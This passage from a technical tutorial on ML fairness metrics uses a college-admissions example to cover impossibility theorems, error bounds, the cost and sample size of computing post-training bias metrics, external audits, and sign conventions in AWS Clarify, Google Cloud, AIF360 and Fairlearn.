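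Bargh and colleagues prove that if TPR and FPR are equal across groups, selection rates can be equal only if base rates are also equal or TPR = FPR. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this result to the features a model learns from. When base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same label, also removes everything that could help predict the label.

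The college's gap changes direction between DPL and DPPL and grows from 0.10 to 0.15. By the formula, no model with equal error rates for both states could increase the gap, and no such model that was better than chance could reverse it. DPL and DPPL alone therefore show that the model treats similar applicants from the two states differently, if "similar" means having the same label. The confusion matrices confirm this, with a TPR of 83% for California and 100% for Florida, and an FPR of 14% for California and 37.5% for Florida. If Florida had California's TPR and FPR, its selection rate would be 28% and DPPL would be +0.07.

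### What the dataset settles in advance

A dataset can't give the value of a post-training metric, but unequal base rates do rule out some combinations of values. The best-known case involves precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that have a positive label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, links precision to the error rates. A group has q × TPR × n true positives and (1 − q) × FPR × n false positives, and the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision. Rearranging gives:

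FPR = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR, their FPRs must be proportional to q / (1 − q). For the college, that ratio is 0.43 for California and 0.25 for Florida. If the model had California's precision (71%) and TPR (83%) in both states, its FPR would have to be 14.3% for Californians and 8.3% for Floridians.

Chouldechova studied the tool behind the COMPAS risk scores. Critics had objected that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and TPR were equal across groups, these base rates would make the FPR for black defendants 1.6 times the FPR for white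 defendants. Both sides could therefore be right about the numbers, and one could have calculated from the labels in advance that the tool could not satisfy both.

The clash arises only if the model makes at least one false positive. Suppose a model accepts half of the applicants labelled "accept" in each state and nobody else. In both states its precision is 100%, its FPR is 0 and its TPR is 50%, even though it is far from perfect. This exception disappears if rejections must also be equally reliable in both states, as in the version of the theorem that Zhao and Gordon give. This model fails that requirement, because 17.6% of the Californians it rejects are labelled "accept", compared with 11.1% of the Floridians.

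Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that output scores. They start from three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% have a positive label.
- People with a positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a negative label have the same average score in both groups.

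All three can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Let x be the average score of people with a positive label and y that of people with a negative label. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate q, so q = qx + (1 − q)y, which rearranges to q / (1 − q) = y / (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where every score is correct and we can't divide by 1 − x.

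How much this matters in practice depends on how strict the conditions are. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly met the conflicting criteria once the researchers allowed small differences. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The college example shows how these findings are compatible. Equal precision and equal TPR force a difference of 6 percentage points in FPR, which an auditor with a tolerance of 10 points would accept and one with a tolerance of 5 would not.

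A different reply is that base rates can change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who choose how to behave partly based on how a classifier will treat them. A designer could then equalise the error rates and set the rewards so that the same share of each group earns a positive label, which would also make precision equal. If good behaviour is generally harder for one group, the designer would have to give the two groups different stakes. This doesn't contradict Chouldechova's result, because it makes the base rates equal. It also doesn't help with an existing dataset, because the people in it have already made their choices.

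### A lower bound on errors

DPL also limits how accurate a model with equal selection rates can be. Zhao and Gordon prove that if DPPL is zero, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the size of DPL. A group's error rate is the share of its members whose prediction differs from their label, (FP + FN) / n.

The proof has two steps. First, a group's selection rate differs from its base rate by (FP − FN) / n, which can't be larger in size than the group's error rate, (FP + FN) / n. Second, the distance between the two base rates, which is the size of DPL, is at most the sum of three distances. These are the distance between California's base rate and selection rate, the distance between the two states' selection rates, and the distance between Florida's selection rate and base rate. If the selection rates are equal, the middle distance is zero, so the other two add up to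 at least the size of DPL, and so do the two groups' error rates.

For the college, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.10. A model that copies the labels but accepts 10 more Floridians reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 0 for California and 0.10 for Florida. Both groups have equal weight in this sum, whatever their sizes. The model is wrong for only 3.3% of all applicants. Zhao and Gordon note that a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group.

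If the selection rates differ, Zhao and Gordon's bound becomes |DPL| − |DPPL|. For Google Cloud's model that is 0.10 − 0.15, which is negative and rules nothing out. Keeping the signs gives a stronger bound. By the identity, DPPL − DPL is the difference between the groups' error terms, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least |DPPL − DPL|. For this model the minimum is 0.25, and the actual total is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45.

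In real models, the two groups' error rates can add up to well over the minimum. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data, the network with the strongest penalty had a selection-rate gap of 0.028, so its two error rates had to add up to at least 0.17. They added up to 0.36, compared with 0.275 for the network without a penalty. The bound therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy a model will lose if its selection rates are made equal.

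All these results assume the labels are correct. If the experts had wrongly rejected 10 Floridians, a model that accepted those 10 and otherwise copied the labels would have a DPPL of zero, and its 10 "errors" would correct the experts' mistakes. The 0.10 would then measure the experts' unfairness instead of a loss of accuracy.

### Can an analyst avoid running the model?

An analyst doesn't need access to a working model if someone has kept its predictions. Laufer and colleagues point out that a record of each person's prediction and group is enough to measure the gap in selection rates. DPPL can be calculated from just four totals, the numbers of people accepted and rejected in each state. Someone must still have run the model on the people the analyst wants to know about. The saved predictions must also come from the right version of the model and the right threshold, as the logistic regression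 showed.

Even when a model is simple enough to read, computing its DPPL usually requires its predictions. Suppose the college accepts anyone with an average grade of at least 85. The rule's DPPL depends on how many applicants from each state have such a grade. Counting them means applying the rule to the records, which is inference even if a person does it by hand. The exceptions are rules that ignore the features. For example, a model that accepts everyone has a DPPL of zero on any dataset.

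With larger models, even a complete copy of the model may not determine its predictions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and thresholds fixed and changed how the computer carried out the arithmetic. A language model with 24 billion parameters, used to classify people as employed or not, selected 45% of people with standard 32-bit arithmetic and 54% in a common 8-bit setup, while the gap between the sexes fell from 0.057 to 0.042. The 8-bit setup also rounds the model's stored numbers, so the arithmetic may not be the only cause. Smaller changes to the arithmetic had little effect. For a smaller language model, 32-bit arithmetic gave the same result as a more precise reference for all 204,204 decisions.

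The dataset and the training recipe together determine the model if the recipe fixes every random choice. For a very crude recipe, the model's predictions can be worked out without training it. If the recipe is "predict the most common label for everyone", the college's labels show that the model will reject all 300 applicants. For most recipes, however, one has to run the recipe to find out what model it produces. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) base their method on the fact that a firm does not know a model's properties until it has trained the model, and that retraining with different random choices can change the selection-rate gap while accuracy stays about the same.

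Most models trained on a given dataset may be similar, and if so, DPL might predict DPPL well. No proof can settle this, because it depends on which datasets and training methods people use. The type of model seems to matter, since Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, found different levels of bias in seven models for recognising facial expressions tested on the same datasets. Even a reliable forecast would be based on the predictions of earlier models, and the next model could still be an exception.

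## The time and cost of obtaining predictions

Computing DPPL for the college takes two divisions and a subtraction, but obtaining the 300 predictions it uses requires a working copy of the model, a machine to run it on and time for it to run. Pre-training metrics need no model, so they take much less time and computing power.

### What the job does

Clarify measures bias in "processing jobs", which are programs that start on a rented machine, do one piece of work and stop. A pre-training job checks its configuration, loads the dataset, computes the metrics from counts and saves a report. A post-training job has more to do. AWS lists the steps, and Hardt and colleagues describe the difficulties they met in building them:

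1. The job starts a temporary endpoint, which AWS calls a "shadow endpoint". This means reserving a second machine and loading the model onto it.
2. The job sends the records to the endpoint in batches. Larger batches mean fewer trips over the network, but a server accepts only so much data per request. Hardt and colleagues started from the largest batch the limit allowed and adjusted the size by experiment.
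3. If a request fails, the job waits and sends it again, and the wait grows after each failure so that a struggling server can recover. AWS's standard software treated some errors as final, so the team had to extend the list of errors worth retrying.
4. The job collects the predictions. In the example in AWS's *Run SageMaker Clarify Processing Jobs for Bias Analysis and Explainability*, the model returns a predicted label and a probability for each record. If a model returns only a probability, the job applies a threshold from the configuration.
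5. The job computes the metrics, deletes the endpoint and saves the report.

Failed requests can affect the result as well as the schedule. If a server rejected very long records, and most of those belonged to one group, that group's selection rate would be calculated from an unrepresentative sample. An analyst can catch this by comparing the number of predictions with the number of records in each group.

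If a company's model is already in use, Clarify can use its existing endpoint. If the analyst names a model instead of an endpoint, Clarify starts a separate server. Hardt and colleagues chose this design because many test requests could interfere with service to real customers and would distort the performance statistics the company collects from its production servers.

Running the model on separate servers makes the job take longer, because it has to wait for the servers to start and for data to cross the network. Hardt and colleagues considered running the model inside the job itself, which would have avoided the network traffic. They decided against it because some models can't run there, and because separate servers let a customer add machines for the model without adding machines for the rest of the job.

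### The 2021 timings

Hardt and colleagues tested how the job scaled by duplicating the records of a small German credit dataset to make datasets of up to a million records. They also timed feature attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

| Job | Records | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training metrics | 1,000,000 | 1 minute | $0.03 |
| Post-training metrics | 1,000,000 | 14 minutes | $0.13 |
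| Feature attributions | 1,000 | 16 minutes | $0.13 |
| Feature attributions | 10,000 | 90 minutes | $0.71 |
| Feature attributions | 100,000 | 811 minutes | $6.43 |

Starting the endpoint took 3 to 5 of the 14 minutes for post-training metrics, and would take about as long for the college's 300 applicants. The other 9 to 11 minutes grow with the number of records, at roughly 0.6 milliseconds per record. At these rates, start-up takes longer than the rest for any dataset smaller than about 270,000 to 560,000 records, which includes most datasets used to study bias.

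A later run fits this pattern. *Fairness and Explainability with SageMaker Clarify*, a worked example that AWS ran in 2023, measures bias on about 30,000 records from the Adult data and gives the job's duration as about 10 minutes. At 0.6 milliseconds each, 30,000 predictions would take 18 seconds, so nearly all of the 10 minutes must have been spent on something else, presumably starting machines.

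Customers' jobs were often much shorter. In the first months after launch, half of the bias jobs finished within a minute and 99% within 11 minutes. The jobs that finished within a minute couldn't have spent three minutes starting an endpoint, so many of them probably computed only pre-training metrics or used existing predictions.

The feature attribution runs work out at about $0.48 an hour for two machines. At that rate, 14 minutes on two machines would cost $0.11, compared with the published $0.13, and one minute on one machine would cost less than half a cent, compared with the published $0.03. The published costs may include billed time outside the reported minutes.

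### Newer measurements of prediction time

The figures above are five years old, and the time per prediction depends heavily on the model. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (Gangwani and Bansal, 2025) reports times for five models run on the same rented machine. Three were ensembles of decision trees, the usual choice for tables. The other two were tabular foundation models, large neural networks that read the labelled training table each time they make predictions instead of being trained separately on each dataset. *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026) reports times for three newer tabular foundation models on a much more powerful graphics chip, Nvidia's H100.

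| Model | Measured prediction time | One million records at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.010 s for 16,300 records | 0.6 seconds |
| Random forest (trees) | 0.147 s for 16,300 records | 9 seconds |
| TabPFN-1.0 | 24.3 s for 16,300 records | 25 minutes |
| TabICL | 148 s for 16,300 records | 2.5 hours |
| TabDPT-Turbo | 0.19 s per 1,000 records | 3 minutes |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.64 s per 1,000 records | 11 minutes |
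| TabICLv2 | 7.75 s per 1,000 records | 2.2 hours |

The last column is simple multiplication, which is reasonable for models like these because *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) shows that prediction time grows linearly with the number of records. Prediction time also depends on the size of the training table, so the times for the foundation models would be different on another dataset.

Hardt and colleagues' case study on the German credit data also uses an XGBoost model. If XGBoost needs less than a second for a million records, then the 9 to 11 minutes in the 2021 test went almost entirely to packing records into requests, sending them, unpacking the answers and computing the metrics. The difference between the machines can't account for a factor of about a thousand.

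This matters more now that AWS tells users to compute the metrics in their own code. If the model is small enough to load into the same script, users don't need to start an endpoint or send requests over a network. The whole post-training measurement then takes seconds, and post-training metrics cost almost the same as pre-training metrics.

### A cost formula

When the model does need its own servers, a simple formula gives the time:

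time = s + N × t / k

Here s is the start-up time, N the number of records, t the time per prediction and k the number of servers working in parallel. If each server costs p per unit of time, the bill for the servers is:

cost = p × k × time = p × (k × s + N × t)

Adding servers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the N × t part of the bill, because the number of predictions stays the same. It also multiplies the start-up cost, since every server has to start.

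For a small tabular model, we can use the 2021 values of 4 minutes for s and 0.6 milliseconds for t. In March 2026, the cloud price tracker Holori's page *ml.c5.2xlarge* listed an AWS server with eight virtual processors at $0.408 an hour.

| Records | Servers | Time | Server cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 4 minutes | $0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 14 minutes | $0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 6.5 minutes | $0.18 |
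| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 minutes | $0.34 |

The machine that sends the requests also adds to the bill. Either it or the model servers can slow the job. Hardt and colleagues found that one model server for every one or two processing machines worked well for feature attributions, but with one for every ten, the model was the bottleneck.

A large language model used as a classifier has a different cost structure. The provider keeps the servers running, so s is close to zero for the analyst, and the price depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes. Suppose the college sends each application with its instructions as a prompt of 500 tokens, and the answer takes 5 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI list these prices in late 2026:

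| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One million applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $52.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $52.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $5,250 |

Anthropic recommends Haiku for tasks such as classification, but the analyst can't switch to it to save money, because the analyst has to measure whichever model the college uses. Longer answers also cost more. If Haiku wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each decision, a million applications would cost about $300 instead of $52.50.

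Time can be more of a problem than money. If each answer takes one second and the analyst sends 50 requests at once, a million applications take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. Sent one at a time, they would take more than 11 days. Providers limit how fast each customer can send requests, which limits how many the analyst can send at once.

### Using predictions that already exist

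Most teams have already run their model on labelled test records to measure its accuracy. If they kept those predictions and can match them to people's groups, computing post-training bias metrics takes no more time or money than computing pre-training metrics. AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files* describes a Clarify setting that specifies which column of the dataset holds the predictions. Clarify gets predictions from the model only if a metric requires them and the dataset has none.

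Saving the model's scores as well as its decisions lets an analyst work out what would happen at a different threshold without running the model again. The same predictions can also be used for every metric and every pair of groups, so a college that has compared Californians with Floridians can compare men with women without generating new ones.

Predictions can also come from production logs. These cover the people the model is used on, but metrics that compare predictions with labels can't be computed until the outcomes are known.

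If the predictions don't exist yet, they are rarely needed urgently. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* lists Batch Transform, which runs a model over a whole dataset without an endpoint for the customer to manage, and charges for machine time. Anthropic takes 50% off its token prices for requests that can wait, which lowers the cost of processing the million applications to $26.25 with Haiku and $2,100 with Fable 5.2.

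Forgetting to delete an endpoint costs more than running a slow job. By Holori's figures, leaving the server in the example on would cost about $298 a month, even if it received no requests.

Using a lower-precision copy of the model is a riskier way to save time or money, because its selection rate may differ from that of the model in use, as Zhang and Chu's experiment showed.

### How many records are enough

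Nobody needs a million predictions to measure a difference in selection rates between two large groups. If the analyst draws a random sample from each group, the 95% margin of error for DPPL is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[q̂_a(1 − q̂_a)/n_a + q̂_d(1 − q̂_d)/n_d]

The margin is widest when both selection rates are near 50%. With equal samples and a target of 2 percentage points, each group then needs 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.02)² = 4,802 records. Other targets give these sizes:

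| Margin of error | Records per group, rates near 50% | Records per group, rates near 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 769 | 146 |
| 2 points | 4,802 | 913 |
| 1 point | 19,208 | 3,650 |
| 0.5 points | 76,832 | 14,599 |

The costs in the right-hand column are easy to underestimate. If a model selects 5% of one group and 4% of the other, a margin of 2 points is too wide to show which group has the higher selection rate, so the analyst would need a smaller margin from further down the table.

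Two samples of 4,802 require 9,604 predictions. With the same prompts as before, these cost $0.50 instead of $52.50 with Haiku, and about $40 instead of $4,200 with Fable 5.2. For the small tabular model on an endpoint, sampling shortens the job from 14 minutes to just over 4. A smaller sample would not shorten it further, because the remaining time is start-up.

The college's dataset is far smaller than these. If its 300 applicants are a random sample from a larger pool, the margin of error on its DPPL of −0.15 is about 0.12.

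Small groups are the exception. If group d is 1% of the records, a simple random sample needs about 480,000 records to include 4,802 of its members. An analyst who knows everyone's group can avoid this by sampling each group separately. But if only 500 members of group d are on record, the margin is 4.6 points with 4,802 members of group a, and it can't fall below 4.4 even with unlimited predictions for group a. Money for those extra predictions would be better spent on finding more people from group d.

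Metrics based on error rates need even larger datasets. The true positive rate depends only on people with a positive label, and 20% of Floridians have one. To find 4,802 of them, the college would need about 24,000 labelled Floridians. It would only have to run the model on those 4,802, however, since it could use the labels to select them beforehand.

### Audits from outside

An outside auditor may have no copy of the model and only limited permission to send it records. But the auditor may not need to measure bias precisely. If a regulator allows a gap in selection rates of up to 5 percentage points, checking whether a model exceeds that limit can take fewer queries than measuring the exact gap.

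*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested a method that sends the model one record at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. After each answer, the method finds the two gaps that best explain the answers so far, one above 5 points and one of 5 points or less. If the larger gap explains the answers 16 times as well as the smaller one, the model fails the audit. If the smaller gap explains them 4.75 times as well as the larger one, the model passes. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the audit ends with no verdict.

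Each audit ran 20 times on neural networks that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. All four models exceeded the limit.

| Data | Network | True gap | Average queries | Audits that failed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Larger | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| Adult | Smaller | 17.1 points | 215 | 100% |
| California survey | Larger | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
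| California survey | Smaller | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 70% |

The remaining audits of the California models ended without a verdict, and none of the four models ever passed. The California audits needed 11 or 12 times as many queries as the Adult audits. The expected ratio was eight or nine, because the Adult gaps are about 12 points over the limit and the California gaps about 4, and the required sample size usually grows with the inverse square of the distance to be detected.

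Audits that used all 4,000 queries gave the right verdict 100% of the time on one California model and 95% of the time on the other. The early-stopping method used about 40% fewer queries but was right 25 percentage points less often. Pitsiorlas and colleagues say that their stopping limits are working values and don't guarantee a particular error rate.

A gap in true positive rates was harder to establish. On the Adult data, the two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 80% and 70% of their audits, respectively, were inconclusive. These gaps were close to the limit, and the audits could use only people with a positive label.

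Auditing selection rates took fewer queries when the auditor could see the raw number that the network converts into a probability. With access to that number, the California audits needed about 700 queries. However, this version compares the average raw number in each group, and two groups can have the same average but different selection rates.

Auditors can also save queries by choosing them carefully. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two small language models to imitate the model being audited. Both must match every answer received so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor next sends the texts on which the two imitations differ most. As answers come in, the range between the two gaps narrows.

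The gap is the difference in AUC between groups, where AUC measures how well the model's scores separate positive from negative labels within each group. To estimate the gap within 0.02 on a toxic-comment detector that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, the method needed 144 queries, while random sampling within groups needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, sorted biographies by occupation, the method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05 on the same task, they needed 148 and 212, so most of the method's advantage was gone.

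Training the imitations repeatedly also takes computing time, which Hartmann and colleagues list as a main limitation. At Haiku's price and 500 tokens per prompt, avoiding 5,800 queries saves about 30 cents, which would hardly pay for the training. The method makes more sense when the model's owner limits queries or when the model is expensive.

### Tests that need extra predictions

Saved predictions and small samples are enough for metrics that use each record as it is. Some tests change the records, so they need new predictions from the model. The simplest is to change a person's group and run the model again. The college could replace "Florida" with "California" in each Floridian's application and see whether the decision changes. If the model doesn't use home state, the decision will never change, even if the name of the applicant's school reveals the state.

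Clarify's "counterfactual fliptest" needs no extra predictions, although it sounds like the same test. It compares each member of group d with the most similar members of group a, using the existing predictions for both.

Other tests alter the features. A partial dependence plot shows how predictions change as one feature takes different values, so every record goes through the model once per value. Feature attributions require many altered copies of each record. AWS's *Endpoint requests for tabular data* confirms that Clarify sends both real and generated records to the endpoint for these two analyses.

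| Test | Extra predictions for the college's 300 applicants |
|---|---|
| Clarify's fliptest | 0 |
| Switch everyone's home state | 300 |
| Partial dependence, one feature with 10 values | 3,000 |
| Feature attributions, 3,000 altered copies each | 900,000 |

The 3,000 copies per record come from the example configuration in Hardt and colleagues' paper, and that number helps explain why 100,000 records could take 811 minutes. A second pair of machines, with newer code that used all of each machine's processors, cut the time to 197 minutes. The analyst chooses the number of copies. AWS's worked example on the Adult data uses only 15 per record and takes about 10 minutes, but its results are somewhat less precise.

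## Computing bias metrics from predictions

AWS describes two ways to look for bias in a model after training. Some metrics need only the model's predictions and each person's group, while others compare the predictions with labels. If the labels are wrong, the metrics that use them will be wrong too.

| Metric | Needed besides the predictions |
|---|---|
| DPPL and the disparate impact ratio (DI) | Group |
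| Conditional demographic disparity in predictions | Group and one further attribute |
| Counterfactual fliptest | Group and features |
| Differences in accuracy, recall, specificity, precision, conditional acceptance and rejection, and types of error | Group and label |
| Generalized entropy index | Label |

### Metrics that need no labels

DI compares the same two selection rates as DPPL, but divides them instead of subtracting:

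DI = q̂_d / q̂_a

For the college, this ratio is 0.50 / 0.35 = 1.43, so the model accepts Floridians 1.43 times as often as Californians. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* treats 1 as parity and values below 1 as a lower selection rate for group d. A ratio shows gaps between low selection rates more clearly than a difference does, but it can make a gap between high rates look small. If a lender approves 98% of group a and 96% of group d, DI is 0.98, yet the lender refuses members of group d twice as often.

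Many analysts check DI against 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) object that US law doesn't determine disparate impact this way. They trace the rule to Californian guidance from 1972, and by one account 80% was a compromise between advocates of 70% and 90%. Regulators used it to decide which employers to examine more closely. A legal finding of disparate impact requires a suitable comparison population, a statistical test and a causal link to a policy, which the employer can still defend as a business necessity. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. On the college data, the chi-squared statistic is 6.25. If the model accepted both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

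Conditional demographic disparity works on predictions exactly as it does on labels. Suppose the 300 applicants had chosen between two programmes, one with many places and one with few:

| Programme | Californians accepted | Floridians accepted | Demographic disparity for Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many places | 40 of 50 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0.131 |
| Few places | 30 of 150 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0 |
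| Both | 70 of 200 (35%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | −0.139 |

The weighted average of the two programmes' disparities is 0.048, so a disparity in Florida's favour becomes a small one against it. AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity in Predicted Labels (CDDPL)* repeats the subgroup formula that leaves out group d, so code should use the version given here.

The counterfactual fliptest compares people with similar features. AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)* gives the formula as:

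FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n_d

F⁺ is the number of people in group d with a negative prediction whose nearest neighbours in group a have a positive one. F⁻ is the number with a positive prediction whose nearest neighbours in group a have a negative one. If 5 of the 50 rejected Floridians resembled accepted Californians, and 25 of the 50 accepted Floridians resembled rejected Californians, FT would be (5 − 25) / 100 = −0.20. The result depends on which features the analyst uses to measure similarity and how they are scaled. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so FT can be zero because there are no flips or because there are 20 in each direction.

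### Metrics that use labels

The remaining comparisons all start from the two confusion matrices. In this table every difference is California minus Florida.

| What it compares | Question for each group | Formula | California | Florida | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often do prediction and label match? | (TP + TN) / n | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Recall | What share of people labelled "accept" does the model accept? | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.83 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
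| Specificity | What share of people labelled "reject" does it reject? | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Precision of acceptances | What share of its acceptances have an "accept" label? | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Precision of rejections | What share of its rejections have a "reject" label? | TN / (TN + FN) | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Conditional acceptance | How many acceptances do the labels contain for each one predicted? | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
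| Conditional rejection | How many rejections do the labels contain for each one predicted? | (TN + FP) / (TN + FN) | 1.08 | 1.60 | −0.52 |
| Treatment equality | How many false negatives are there for each false positive? | FN / FP | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. AWS's names for the two precision metrics are easy to misread. *Difference in Acceptance Rates (DAR)* defines its metric as the gap in precision, which is 0.31 for the college, whereas the college's acceptance rates in the ordinary sense are 35% and 50%.

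The accuracy difference is the least specific of these metrics. The model makes 30 errors in each state, and the gap of 0.15 arises because California has twice as many applicants. AWS's *Accuracy Difference (AD)* notes that the metric can't distinguish false positives from false negatives, so two groups can have equal accuracy even if one group's errors are mostly wrongful rejections and the other's are mostly wrongful acceptances.

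Treatment equality is meant for that situation. In an example from AWS's *Treatment Equality (TE)*, a lender's model is 86% accurate for both groups. Group a has 8 false negatives and 6 false positives, and group d has 5 and 2. The ratios of false negatives to false positives are 1.33 and 2.5, so wrongful refusals make up more of group d's errors. But the metric is fragile. If the model had correctly refused one of the two people in group d whom it wrongly approved, group d's ratio would have doubled to 5, and with no false positives it would be undefined.

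Conditional acceptance is a group's base rate divided by its selection rate. False positives and false negatives cancel in this ratio, so even an inaccurate model can have a ratio of 1. Comparing DPPL with DPL has the same weakness.

The generalized entropy index (GE) measures how unevenly a model's errors fall on individuals, whatever their group. Each person receives a "benefit" b, equal to the prediction minus the label plus 1. That makes 2 for a false positive, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a false negative. In the version that AWS's *Generalized entropy (GE)* describes, the index is:

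GE = ½ × [mean of b² / (mean of b)² − 1]

The college has 50 false positives, 10 false negatives and 240 correct predictions, so its GE is 0.071. AWS gives the range as 0 to 0.5, but the formula can give higher values. If 90% of applicants had an "accept" label and a model rejected everyone, GE would be 4.5.

AIF360 also offers a between-group version, which can be computed by replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The averages are 1.05 for California and 1.30 for Florida, and the between-group index is 0.005. So about 92% of the unevenness is among applicants from the same state, which a comparison of the two states would not measure.

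### Why the metrics disagree

Florida has the higher selection rate and recall, while California has the higher accuracy, specificity and precision of acceptances. This pattern arises because the model accepts Floridians very readily. It accepts all 20 with an "accept" label, which gives perfect recall, but it also accepts 30 with a "reject" label, and those false positives lower the other three rates. The impossibility results show that some disagreement between metrics is unavoidable when base rates differ. Much of the disagreement here, though, comes from mixing two questions: which applicants the model treats more generously, and for which applicants it is more often right.

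The harm that each kind of error does can help an analyst choose. Suppose a false positive does one unit of harm and a false negative does c units. The harm per applicant is then (10c + 20) / 200 in California and 30 / 100 in Florida. If c is 1, these are the ordinary error rates, and the harm per applicant is twice as high in Florida as in California. The two are equal when c is 4, and California's is higher when c is greater than 4. If an undeserved place does an applicant no harm, only the false negatives count, and all ten are in California.

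When a model screens applicants for college places or jobs, the main harm to an applicant is usually being wrongly rejected, which is a reason to compare recall between groups. Recall alone is not enough, because a model that accepts everyone has a recall difference of zero. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equal Opportunity Difference* notes that the recall difference may miss unfairness towards people who should not receive the positive outcome, and that raising one group's recall might also raise its false positive rate. In lending, a false positive can also hurt a borrower who can't repay. In fraud detection and predictions of reoffending, false positives cause the harm, so the false positive rate matters more. Precision matters most when somebody will act on each prediction without checking it.

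Google Cloud and AWS differ on what a false positive means for the person. Google Cloud interprets the specificity gap of 0.23 to mean that the model is more correct when it rejects Californians, and says that in general a positive value may indicate bias in favour of the first group. For *Specificity difference (SD)*, AWS treats a false positive as a loan given too generously. By that interpretation, the same gap is a bias against California, because its applicants get fewer undeserved acceptances.

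AWS is not consistent about this either. On its page about the precision of acceptances, AWS counts extra false positives as a possible bias against the group that has them. If the college followed both pages, it would treat Florida's 30 false positives as evidence of bias against California under one page and against Florida under the other. An analyst should decide how a false positive affects people before looking at the sign of any metric.

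### Signs and the order of subtraction

The sign also depends on which group the software subtracts. For the college, three tools give these values:

| Comparison | Google Cloud | AWS | AIF360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 (error rates) |
| Recall | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Specificity | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.23 (false positive rates) |

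AIF360 subtracts the advantaged group's value from the disadvantaged group's. For accuracy and specificity, its results match Google Cloud's only because it also compares errors instead of correct predictions, which reverses the sign a second time. AWS usually subtracts the disadvantaged group's value from the advantaged group's, but it reverses the order for specificity, both rejection metrics and treatment equality.

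Fairlearn, Microsoft's open-source library, subtracts the smallest selection rate from the largest and divides the smallest by the largest. For the college's model, the difference is 0.15 and the ratio is 0.70, but neither shows which state has the higher rate. The ratio has an advantage over DI in automatic checks. A script that flags models with a DI below 0.8 would pass the college's model, whose DI is 1.43, even though Californians' selection rate is only 0.70 of Floridians'.

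AIF360's function for the difference in selection rates, a post-training metric, returns the difference in base rates, a pre-training metric, if the analyst passes it only the labels. For the college, it would return −0.10 instead of +0.15. AIF360 can also average the gaps in true and false positive rates. If one gap is +0.2 and the other is −0.2, the signed average is zero, so the version that uses absolute values is safer.

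Google Cloud misinterprets the sign of the difference in error types in its documentation. In its example, California has 10 false negatives and 20 false positives, while Florida has no false negatives and 30 false positives. Google Cloud correctly calculates the difference as 10/20 − 0/30 = 0.5. The value is positive because California has more false negatives relative to false positives, but Google Cloud takes it to mean that the model leans more towards false positives for California than for Florida. Google Cloud also calls false negatives Type I errors and false positives Type II errors, which is the opposite of standard usage.

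AWS gets −0.5 for the same metric. An earlier version of its page used the inverse ratios, false positives over false negatives, which would be undefined for the college because Florida has no false negatives. AWS's summary table still gives the earlier definition.

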